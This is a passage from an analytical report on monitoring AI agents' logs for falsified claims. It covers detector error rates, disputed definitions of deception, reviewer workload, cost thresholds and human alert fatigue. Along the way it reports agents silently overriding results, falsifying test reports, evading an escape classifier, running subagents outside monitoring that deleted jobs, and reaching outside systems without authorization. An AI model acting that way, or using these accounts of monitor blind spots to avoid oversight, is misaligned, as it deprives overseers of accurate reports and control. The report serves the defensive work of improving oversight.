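Adeniji and colleagues call it a silent override when an agent replaces a corrupted result without rerunning the calculation or commenting on the error. They found that the share of silent overrides ranged from 10 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra to 85 percent for Mistral Large 3. They left out cases where the log did not show which value the agent had used. The figures are approximate because the detector that produced them makes mistakes.

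The verification detector counts a check only when the agent repeats an earlier calculation, so it records no verification when the agent silently overrides a bad calculator result. That is correct under the rule, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the agent had accepted the bad result. A flag on such a log may still have some merit, because the agent did not mention that its calculator had failed, which a user might well want to know.

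### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

One researcher's own reading of the logs matched the verification labels on 67 of 81 logs, or 83 percent. The published counts imply the following table.

| | Reviewer: agent checked | Reviewer: agent did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: agent checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: agent did not check | 2 | 63 |

In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector counted a repeated calculation as a check, for example when the agent was stuck in a loop. An audit for skipped checks would wrongly pass those logs. In the other two, the agent said that a result was wrong and explained why but did not recalculate, so the audit would wrongly flag them.

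The 83 percent makes the detector look better than it is. A program that always answered "did not check" would agree with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 logs, or 93 percent, without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the detector and the reviewer used each label as often as they did, but independently of each other. The detector labeled 16 of the 81 logs "checked" and the reviewer labeled 6. By chance, both would label 1.5 percent of logs "checked" (16/81 × 6/81) and 74.3 percent "did not check" (65/81 × 75/81). *P*ₑ is therefore 75.8 percent, and kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Adeniji and colleagues describe 0.29 as only fair.

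Kappa can also mislead when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 logs and agree on 99 percent of them. Kappa is 0.98 if each reviewer flags 500 logs, but only 0.49 if each flags ten. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, provides a real example. Kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but about zero for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

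For this reason Tang and colleagues report percent agreement instead of kappa. Neither number is enough on its own for an audit of rare faults. The four counts in the table are more useful, because they show that only 4 of the detector's 16 "checked" labels were correct.

The reviewer had seen the automatic labels, which could have increased agreement. Adeniji and colleagues therefore had two other people label 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing them. These two agreed on 30 of the 40 logs about whether the agent had verified its work, and kappa was again 0.29. The detector's rule is crude, but people also find it hard to tell from a log whether an agent has checked something.

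### Relayed errors

An agent can make a false statement by accurately repeating what a tool returned. In this invented excerpt, the tool shows at most 50 invoices and does not mention the limit:

```
13:15:40  list_invoices  month=May   "Found 50 invoices"
13:16:02  message        "There were 50 invoices in May."
```

If the database holds 212 invoices for May, the message is false, but the agent saw nothing to suggest that. *Who Verifies the Tools?* found the same defect in a real tool for a historical archive. The tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" for 1920, although the archive had 4,772.

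Agents often have no way to notice such errors. Adeniji and colleagues also gave agents chemistry questions that required looking up molecular energies, and sometimes made the lookup return a wrong value. The log showed which value the agent used in 702 of these cases, and in 681 of them the agent used the wrong one. Agents cannot work out these energies themselves, as they can the results of simple arithmetic.

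A detector that compares an agent's statements with the facts will flag errors the agent only relayed, and may treat them as lies. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Inter-Agent Influence*, when they tested whether one agent could get another to approve a flawed proposal. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged false claims by comparing the first agent's statements with the scenario's documents. When they audited 104 transcripts, they found that 23 percent of these flags were wrong.

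Many of the wrong flags fell into five groups. The agent had:

- relayed text that a tool returned
- stated a role that its instructions assigned to it
- repeated a document it had been given
- said that it could not alter the work it had submitted
- stated a hedged fact more firmly than the source did

Smith and colleagues removed all 5,843 findings of these five kinds, or 6.4 percent of the 91,114 total. If 23 percent of all findings were wrong, there were about 21,000 errors, and this correction removed little more than a quarter of them. This estimate is rough because the audited transcripts may not be typical, but it suggests that many wrong flags fell outside the five groups. The rates also come from an unusual setting, since the researchers had told many of the agents to persuade, deceive or coerce.

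### Errors that survive a second reading

A false alarm caused by a random slip will probably disappear when another judge reads the log, but the causes described above are systematic. If an edit is missing from the log, it is missing for every judge that reads it, and a judge that mistakes one relayed tool result for a lie is likely to make the same mistake again.

The company with 100,000 logs a week gets 999 false flags from its detector. Suppose it sends them to a second judge that wrongly confirms 10 percent of false flags. If the detector and the judge make errors independently, about 100 false flags remain. But if 400 of the 999 come from an error that both make, the judge confirms all 400 and about 60 of the others, so about 460 remain. These numbers are invented, but judge models do share errors.

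Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one benchmark. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. The effective number of independent judges in a group of *n* is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), so these three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

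Comparing two answers is a different task from auditing a log, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of judge, called a decision model, also tended to make the same mistakes when grading work against a set of criteria.

The study by Tang and colleagues seems to contradict this, because GPT-5.4 rejected nearly half of its own records. But the second prompt described eight kinds of mistake to look for. In a separate test, the researchers removed those descriptions and kept only the general instruction to check whether the evidence supported the claim, and the share of records that passed rose from 56 to 74 percent. They examined 30 of the additional records that passed by hand, and 27 were false alarms. The model could recognize many of its mistakes when given descriptions of them, but far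 fewer when simply asked to check its work. The descriptions came from people who had read the records, so this method does not help with mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Disputed definitions

Even a careful reader with a complete log cannot settle whether some flags are correct, because definitions of deception differ. Two published definitions give different answers for the invoice log. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, does not count reliance on a corrupted tool result as deception if the agent had no reason to recognize the problem. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats intent as impossible to identify from a transcript. It counts any important statement that conflicts with the reference facts as deception, so the claim about 50 invoices would qualify if the auditor had the database.

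Under ASSERT, a later correction does not undo an earlier misrepresentation. The agent that miscounted a to-do list and then corrected itself would therefore still count as deceptive if the number mattered to the user. An auditor looking for deliberate falsification would probably call this a false alarm.

The wording of the question can also change the verdict. *Who Verifies the Tools?* tested judge models on 46 false answers that agents had given because of misleading tool output. When the judges were given only that output and asked whether it supported the answers, they accepted 96 percent. When they were also given the missing facts, they accepted 61 percent. When they were given the same facts but asked whether the answers were correct, they accepted none.

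Facts can also be disputed when sources differ. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that an automated verifier had rejected. The study concerns medical answers, but its categories would also fit agent logs. Of the rejected claims, 284 contradicted the guidelines and 235 were consistent with them. Another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Whether the verifier was wrong about those 87 depends on which source the auditor treats as authoritative.

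Smith and colleagues hired 247 annotators to check samples of their judge's work. The annotators confirmed 85 percent of the false-claim findings they rated. But when two annotators rated the same finding, they agreed only 77 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.01. This means they showed almost no agreement on which findings were wrong. It does not prove that they answered at random, because kappa is unreliable when nearly all answers are the same.

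The researchers also read 48 cases in which annotators had disagreed with the judge, mostly about labels other than false claims. In 12 cases, the judge had not followed its own rules. Almost all of the other 36 disagreements came from ambiguous definitions. One question, for example, was whether the agent had changed its proposal. The judge counted offers to change it at any point in the conversation, while the annotators counted only those made before the other agent rejected the proposal. The question's wording supports the judge's reading, but the annotators had independently chosen the other one.

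## What the flags cost in reviewers' time

To check a flag, a reviewer has to find out what the agent actually did. Suppose this takes 15 minutes on average. At the company with 100,000 logs a week, reviewing the detector's 1,089 weekly flags would take 272 hours, which is full-time work for nearly seven people. Only 90 of the flags are correct, so the company would spend about three hours of review on each falsified log it finds.

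The three hours are the review time per flag, 0.25 hours, divided by the precision, 0.083. This assumes that all flags take the same time to review, but true and false flags may take very different amounts of time. Because false flags are eleven times as numerous, the total depends mainly on how quickly a reviewer can dismiss one. If reviewers needed 2 minutes to dismiss a false flag and an hour to document a true one, the week's flags would take 123 hours. If those times were reversed, the flags would take 1,002 hours, or a week's work for 25 people.

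The 15 minutes is an assumption, and flags that call for expert judgment could take much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When a detector flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, which someone practiced only at sorting alerts could not do.

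### Longer logs and missing events

Long logs take longer to review, and they also get more flags if the detector checks each entry separately. For the next table, suppose a review takes 5 minutes plus 6 seconds per entry, so a log of 100 entries takes 15 minutes. A detector that gives one verdict per log has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent at every length. A detector that gives one verdict per entry has the same rate on logs of 100 entries, but its rate rises with length because its errors are independent. Both detectors catch 90 of the 100 falsified logs.

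| Entries per log | Minutes per flag | Verdict per log: hours a week | Verdict per entry: flags a week | Verdict per entry: hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 272 | 1,089 | 272 |
| 500 | 55 | 998 | 4,986 | 4,570 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 1,906 | 9,642 | 16,870 |

When a detector gives a verdict on each entry, logs ten times as long produce about nine times as many flags, and each flag takes seven times as long to review, so the work grows 62-fold. Real growth would be slower, because false flags tend to cluster in the same logs. If the detector points to the suspect entry, as CAISI's reviewer models do by returning message numbers, the reviewer can skip most of the reading.

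A pointer helps less with an omission, because the log has no entry for the missing event. To confirm that an agent never ran the tests, a reviewer has to rule out every place where a test run could be. Reading a log of 500 entries at 6 seconds each takes 50 minutes, whereas finding a test run at a random position takes 25 minutes on average. A text search is faster but finds only the commands the reviewer thinks of, and the agent may have started the tests through a script with an unrelated name. If the agent delegated work, each subagent's log of the same length adds another 50 minutes.

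Even then, the agent may have run the tests without the log recording them. The reviewer can look for other evidence, such as the test server's records, or leave the flag open. Of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 14 percent stayed unresolved. At that rate, about 154 of the company's flags would remain open each week, after reviewers had spent 39 hours on them without reaching a verdict.

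Reviewers cannot settle some cases however long they spend on them. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an agent at Anthropic that started subagents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. One of the subagents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the subagents ran outside Anthropic's monitoring and left no record.

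### Backlogs and bursts

If the company employs five reviewers, each working 40 hours a week and settling four flags an hour, they settle 800 flags a week. Since 1,089 arrive, the backlog grows by 289 a week. After ten weeks it contains 2,890 flags, and a new flag waits 3.6 weeks if the reviewers always take the oldest first. After a year the backlog is about 15,000 flags and the wait is nearly 19 weeks. About 1,240 of the waiting flags are on falsified logs. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, then from about the twelfth week on, newly flagged logs would be deleted before a reviewer reached them.

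Seven reviewers can settle 1,120 flags a week, which is just enough. In the simplest model from queueing theory, flags arrive at random at an average rate λ. The team, treated as one fast reviewer, settles them at an average rate μ, with review times that also vary at random. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from flag to verdict is

1 / (μ − λ)

For seven reviewers, the average waiting time is 1/31 of a week, or 1.3 working hours. If the number of flags rose from 1,089 to 1,115 a week, the average would be a fifth of a week, or 8 working hours. At 1,122 flags, only 3 percent more than 1,089, the team could not keep up and the waiting time would grow without limit. A company that hires exactly enough reviewers for an average week is therefore close to a permanent backlog.

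The formula also assumes a steady average rate, but an incident can produce thousands of flags at once. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study of how AI developers delegate their research to AI agents, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing them would take 100 weeks. The researchers concede that staff could probably work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

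Their calculation is optimistic in that it leaves no time for the flags that would have arrived anyway. A team can only work through a backlog with its spare capacity. If the company with 1,089 weekly flags received 5,000 extra ones, seven reviewers could handle only 31 of them a week and would need about three years. Eight reviewers would need 26 weeks, and ten would need about ten weeks. Employing a few more reviewers than an ordinary week requires adds little to the payroll and clears the backlog from an incident much sooner.

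While flags wait for review, agents that are still running can cause more harm and set off more flags. The response can be slow even without a queue. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent reached an external chatbot. The company's monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before staff stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole interval from the agent's action to the remedy, because the wait for review can be short even when the rest of the response is slow. For an audit of finished runs, a delay of a few days may be acceptable.

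### Flag volumes in practice

Pistillo and colleagues combine figures on the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use from the company's August 2026 risk report and a paper by its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies that they scan about 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

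At 15 minutes each, 100,000 flags would take 25,000 hours a week to review, the work of 625 full-time reviewers, while 50 flags take 12.5 hours. Anthropic uses automated filtering and summaries to select the few transcripts that people see. If staff picked 50 flags at random, each flag would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed, so whether a serious case reaches a person depends almost entirely on the filter. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively tested either the summaries or the human review.

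The monitors look for misbehavior in general, and false reporting is only one form of it. The figures measure the reviewers' workload, but not the monitors' precision for falsification. Even a count of confirmed cases among the 50 transcripts would not give the precision of the 100,000 flags, because the filter picks the transcripts that look most serious.

Anthropic does not seem to have a growing backlog, since its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. It can keep up only because nobody intends to read the other 99,950 flagged transcripts. When an audit produces more flags than reviewers have time to read, some go unread, and the auditor can either choose which ones or leave that to the order of the queue.

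An auditor can also reduce the number of flags by scanning fewer logs. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitors for internal traffic cover 25 percent of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of most other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. The commentary also reports that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

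Security operations centers, the teams that watch company networks for intrusions, have dealt with excessive alerts for longer. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts at these centers face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. At 15 minutes each, even 1,000 alerts would occupy 31 analysts for an eight-hour shift. A team of ten reviewing them all in one shift would have less than five minutes for each. That may be enough to recognize a familiar false alarm, but it is too short to search for a missing event.

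### When a flag is worth reviewing

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a flag, *p* the probability that the flag is correct, and *V* the value of catching the fault. The review pays for itself on average if

*p* × *V* > *c*

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $15. At the detector's precision of 8.3 percent, reviewing the flags is worthwhile if a catch is worth more than $182. The value of a catch, *V*, is the harm that the company can still prevent or repair, so it may be far less than the total harm the falsification causes. If a false test report has already led to a faulty release, discovering that the report is false can limit the damage but not undo the release. Reviewers may also miss real faults. If they recognize 80 percent of them, the break-even value rises to $227.

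Applying the rule to the average precision can be misleading, because some flags are much more likely to be correct than others. To decide how strict the detector should be, the company has to compare the time reviewers spend on the additional flags at each setting with the additional faults those flags reveal. In the next table, the first row is an invented strict setting, the second is the current detector, the third is the lower threshold from the earlier example, and the last has reviewers reading every log.

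| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Logs reviewed | Weekly cost | Cost per additional fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 160 | $2,400 | $40 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | $16,335 | $465 |
| 99% | 3% | 3,096 | $46,440 | $3,345 |
| 100% | 100% | 100,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,453,560 |

If a catch is worth $300, the current setting has a net benefit of $10,665 a week, since its average cost per catch is $182. The strict setting has a higher net benefit, $15,600 a week, because each of the 30 additional faults that the current setting finds costs $465. At $1,000 per catch, the current setting has the highest net benefit of the four, and at $10,000 the lower threshold does.

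The same reasoning gives a general formula for the best threshold. Let *C*ᶠ be the cost of a false alarm and *C*ᵐ the net loss from passing a faulty log instead of flagging it. Flagging a log that is faulty with probability *p* is worthwhile if the expected loss from passing it is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p* × *C*ᵐ > (1 − *p*) × *C*ᶠ

If every review costs *c*, then *C*ᶠ is *c* and *C*ᵐ is *V* − *c*, and the condition simplifies to the earlier rule, *p* × *V* > *c*. Here, however, *p* is the probability for a log with a particular score. By Bayes' rule in odds form, *p* / (1 − *p*) equals *b* / (1 − *b*) × *L*, where *b* is the base rate and *L* is the likelihood ratio for that score. The company should therefore flag the log if

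*L* > (1 − *b*) / *b* × *C*ᶠ / *C*ᵐ

If higher scores always mean a higher *L*, the best threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. *L* is also the slope of the ROC curve at that score. For a catch worth $1,500 and a base rate of 0.1 percent, the right side is 999 × 15 / 1,485, or about 10. The company should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional percentage point of false alarms brings at least ten more points of detection. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, each point of false alarms would have to bring about 100 points of detection, which no detector can sustain beyond the first point.

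By the same formula, low precision can be acceptable when the harm is severe. If catching a fault is worth $1 million, a $15 review is justified whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 67,000. Reading every log would still not be worthwhile, because at the lower threshold the 96,904 unflagged logs contain only one faulty log, and finding it would cost $1.45 million.

Anthropic ran a search of this kind after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of relevant ones, including an incident from January 2026. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic describes scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million. A second scan of these found the four incidents already known, which involved seven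 runs, and nothing else as serious.

That is fewer than one serious run per million flags. Most of the flags may have correctly identified internet access, and the seven runs exclude milder misbehavior, but the flags had extremely low precision for finding serious incidents. Human review at $15 per flag would have cost $138 million, or about $35 million per incident. Anthropic had Claude examine the flagged transcripts instead. Using a model lowers *c*, so a company can afford to follow up much weaker evidence if the model recognizes the serious cases.

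The rule has to change when reviewers have no spare time, because reviewing one flag then means leaving another unread. The company gets the most from its reviewers by ranking flags by *p* × *V* per minute of review. A flag with a 5 percent chance of revealing a $10,000 fault in 15 minutes is worth about $33 a minute. A flag with a 40 percent chance of revealing a $500 fault in 5 minutes is worth $40 a minute, so it should come first, although the possible loss is much smaller.

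These values are hard to estimate, but ranking agents roughly is still better than treating them all the same. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and should focus on the agents that can do the most harm. An agent that summarizes meeting notes needs less attention than one that checks loan applications for compliance. The second agent has a larger *V* in the formula, so its logs should have a lower threshold.

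### Halted work, wrong accusations and training data

If a flag has consequences before anyone checks it, *C*ᶠ includes more than review time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for models probing or escaping a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the company's detector also ended every run it flagged, and each interrupted run lost an hour of work, its 999 false flags would waste 999 hours a week, nearly four times the 272 hours its staff spend on review.

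A backlog can delay work that nobody has flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice, faster than it could check them. People had to decide on each flagged environment, and flawed ones accumulated faster than staff could filter or repair them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of the backlog and partly to stop accidental training on the models' written reasoning. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Some of these flags were correct. Correct flags can stop work too, and the repairs take time that a count of review hours leaves out.

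False flags can also lead a company to blame the wrong people. Suppose 2,000 employees each account for 50 of the company's 100,000 weekly logs. If errors are independent, an employee whose agents are honest has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false flag in a given week. Someone who accounts for 500 logs can expect five false flags a week. A manager who ranked employees by their number of flags would mostly be ranking them by how much they used the agents.

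The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which flags alone would have been a poor basis for accusations. For almost a year, Anthropic had mistakenly disabled its blocking filters for biological content on contractor traffic. It later had a model search the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that 62 of the flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming (deliberately testing a model with harmful requests), and that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. Many flags that looked alarming from the text alone could be explained by who had sent the messages and why.

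The damage can last longer if a developer uses the flags to train its next model. If the developer labeled all 1,089 flagged logs as dishonest, 92 percent of the labels would be wrong, and training would penalize the model mostly for honest work. Discarding the flagged logs would be safer, since it would remove only about 1 percent of the honest ones. But false flags are more common on unusual runs, such as those with retries or faulty tools, so the model would lose examples of reporting such problems honestly.

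Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid flags without behaving better. When Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so models kept training in them. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably make each review take longer.

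## How repeated false alarms weaken human oversight

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts, most of them false. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false flags may dismiss the twelfth too quickly, even if it is correct. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, when they have been watching for a long time, and when they trust a machine that has reported no problem. Psychologists have studied these effects mainly with alarms, X-ray images and emails, but a few recent experiments involve AI agents.

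### Alarms that are usually wrong

People respond less to an alarm that has often been false, a tendency psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The other 10 percent followed an all-or-none strategy.

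Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because a person who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real events. At the company with 100,000 logs a week, 90 of the detector's 1,089 flags, or 8.3 percent, are correct. Reviewers who matched that rate would properly examine only 90 flags and find about seven of the 90 falsified logs among the flags.

That figure is an extrapolation to well below the 25 percent that Bliss and colleagues tested. The students also had another task to attend to, whereas answering flags is a log reviewer's job. A reviewer is more likely to dismiss a flag after a glance than to ignore it completely.

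The cry-wolf effect does not appear everywhere. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and did not miss more of them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the traffic.

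The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, a far higher share than in the company's queue. The biggest difference from log review is that a controller can see the danger without the alarm, while a log reviewer usually opens a log only because a detector flagged it.

False alarms can also make a warning useless to people who do not ignore it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports driving experiments with warnings that were 80 percent reliable. The warnings helped people spot hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner when the only errors were in timing, but gave no benefit when the errors included false alarms. Hazards were more common in one experiment than in the other, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

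When a detection rule keeps flagging a harmless program, security analysts sometimes write an exclusion so that the rule ignores it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. A reviewer who ignores one kind of flag when busy may look at it again later, but an excluded event never reaches a reviewer. If a company excluded all logs with repeated tool calls, for example, an agent that falsified a retry would go unnoticed until somebody removed the exclusion.

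### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the effect with road hazards, baggage images and skin lesions, among others.

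Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned to screen baggage. The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3 to 1 percent. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case had been inserted.

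In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected cancer.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the session, but they could not run the experiment with only the prevalence changed.

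Log review involves reading text and checking facts rather than finding a shape in a picture. The closest experiment is in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), where participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at noticing the remaining attacks as software filters out more of them.

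Reviewers who read only flagged logs are in a better position, because 8.3 percent of those logs are falsified, which is close to the 10 percent condition in the experiment with tools. The paradox applies to people who read logs that the detector has passed, of which only about 1 in 9,900 is falsified.

A particular kind of fault can still be extremely rare among the flags. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a mobile game in which players screen baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If one of the company's 90 true flags each week involved an edited tool result, edited results would make up 0.09 percent of the queue. Reviewers who mostly confirm invented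 test results might not think to look for edited ones.

Some misses in these experiments are accidental. When nearly every answer is "nothing there", people start to give it automatically. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarizes research in which the effect of rarity on misses disappeared in simple searches once people could correct their last answer. It persisted in difficult searches, which are a better comparison for checking an agent's claims.

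### The reviewer's decision criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss more faults. It assumes that each log gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that faulty logs give more on average than sound ones, although the two groups overlap. One reason is lower sensitivity, which means that sound and faulty logs have become harder to tell apart. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The other reason is a stricter criterion, which means that the reviewer now requires more evidence before calling a log faulty.

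Let *H* be the share of faulty logs that the reviewer calls faulty and *F* the share of sound logs that the reviewer calls faulty. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean. The criterion *c* is zero for an unbiased reviewer and positive for one who leans toward "sound". The mammogram results give these values:

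| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (*H*) | 70% | 88% |
| False positives (*F*) | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity *d*′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists demanded more evidence before calling a case positive (a stricter criterion) and were also less able to tell the cases apart (lower sensitivity). False positives fell from 27 to 20 percent, while misses rose from 12 to 30 percent. The stricter criterion alone would have raised misses to about 17 percent, and lower sensitivity would account for the rest. This split is rough because the difference in false positives could be due to chance. According to Chen and Howe, studies consistently find that rarity makes the criterion stricter, but findings on whether it lowers sensitivity are mixed.

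A stricter criterion can be sensible when few flags are correct. Suppose a reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.8 wants to make as few errors as possible. If half the flags are correct, a reviewer using the best criterion misses 18 percent of faults and wrongly confirms 18 percent of false flags. If only 8.3 percent are correct, the best criterion is stricter, and the reviewer wrongly confirms about 1 percent of false flags but misses 67 percent of faults.

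The second policy makes sense only if missing a falsification is no worse than wrongly confirming one. If a miss is eleven times as bad, the best criterion is the same as for a balanced queue. A company that tells its reviewers only to "get it right" may therefore lead even careful reviewers to dismiss most true flags.

### Attention over a long shift

Attention can also decline with time on the task, whatever the share of true alarms. This effect, called the vigilance decrement, is hard to separate from the low-prevalence effect because long watches tend to contain few events. In a simulated video surveillance experiment, participants saw two threats in two hours. They failed to detect the threats correctly about 45 percent of the time, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), which could be due to boredom, the rarity of threats or both.

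Changes in the criterion over a watch are easier to see. In *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, participants raised false alarms 15 percent of the time in the first of four periods, 10 percent in the second and between 7 and 8 percent in the last two. They may have improved with practice, but if sensitivity stays the same, fewer false alarms mean more misses. For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.8, reducing false alarms from 15 to 7.5 percent would lower detection from 78 to 64 percent.

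A lapse of attention should do less damage in log review than in a traditional vigilance experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are fleeting, while a screening image stays up until the expert moves on. A log stays up too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can reread it, but only if they notice the lapse. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time.

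*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security teams, includes this decline in its definition of alert fatigue. If *Q*(*t*) is an analyst's accuracy after *t* hours of a shift, the loss is

Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

and fatigue is present when this or another measure, such as the analyst's false-positive rate, exceeds a limit that the site has set.

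When most flags are false, accuracy is as misleading a measure for reviewers as it is for detectors. A reviewer who began the day with the radiologists' rates from the session, finding 88 percent of faults and wrongly confirming 27 percent of false flags, would be right about 74 percent of the company's flags. If the same reviewer gave up by the afternoon and dismissed every flag, accuracy would rise to 92 percent even though the reviewer no longer found any faults.

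### Trust in a system that reports no problem

People who ignore a detector's alarms may still trust it when it raises none. Both habits fit what reviewers at the company see, since 92 percent of flags are false and 99.99 percent of passed logs are sound. Reviewers who trust the detector this way can miss kinds of fault that it never flags. People tend to check a reliable machine less and less, which psychologists call automation complacency. In *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (RTInsights, 2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that better monitors can worsen this complacency, because false alarms annoy people until they fix the cause, while nobody complains about a missed case. Coney offers no measurements of this.

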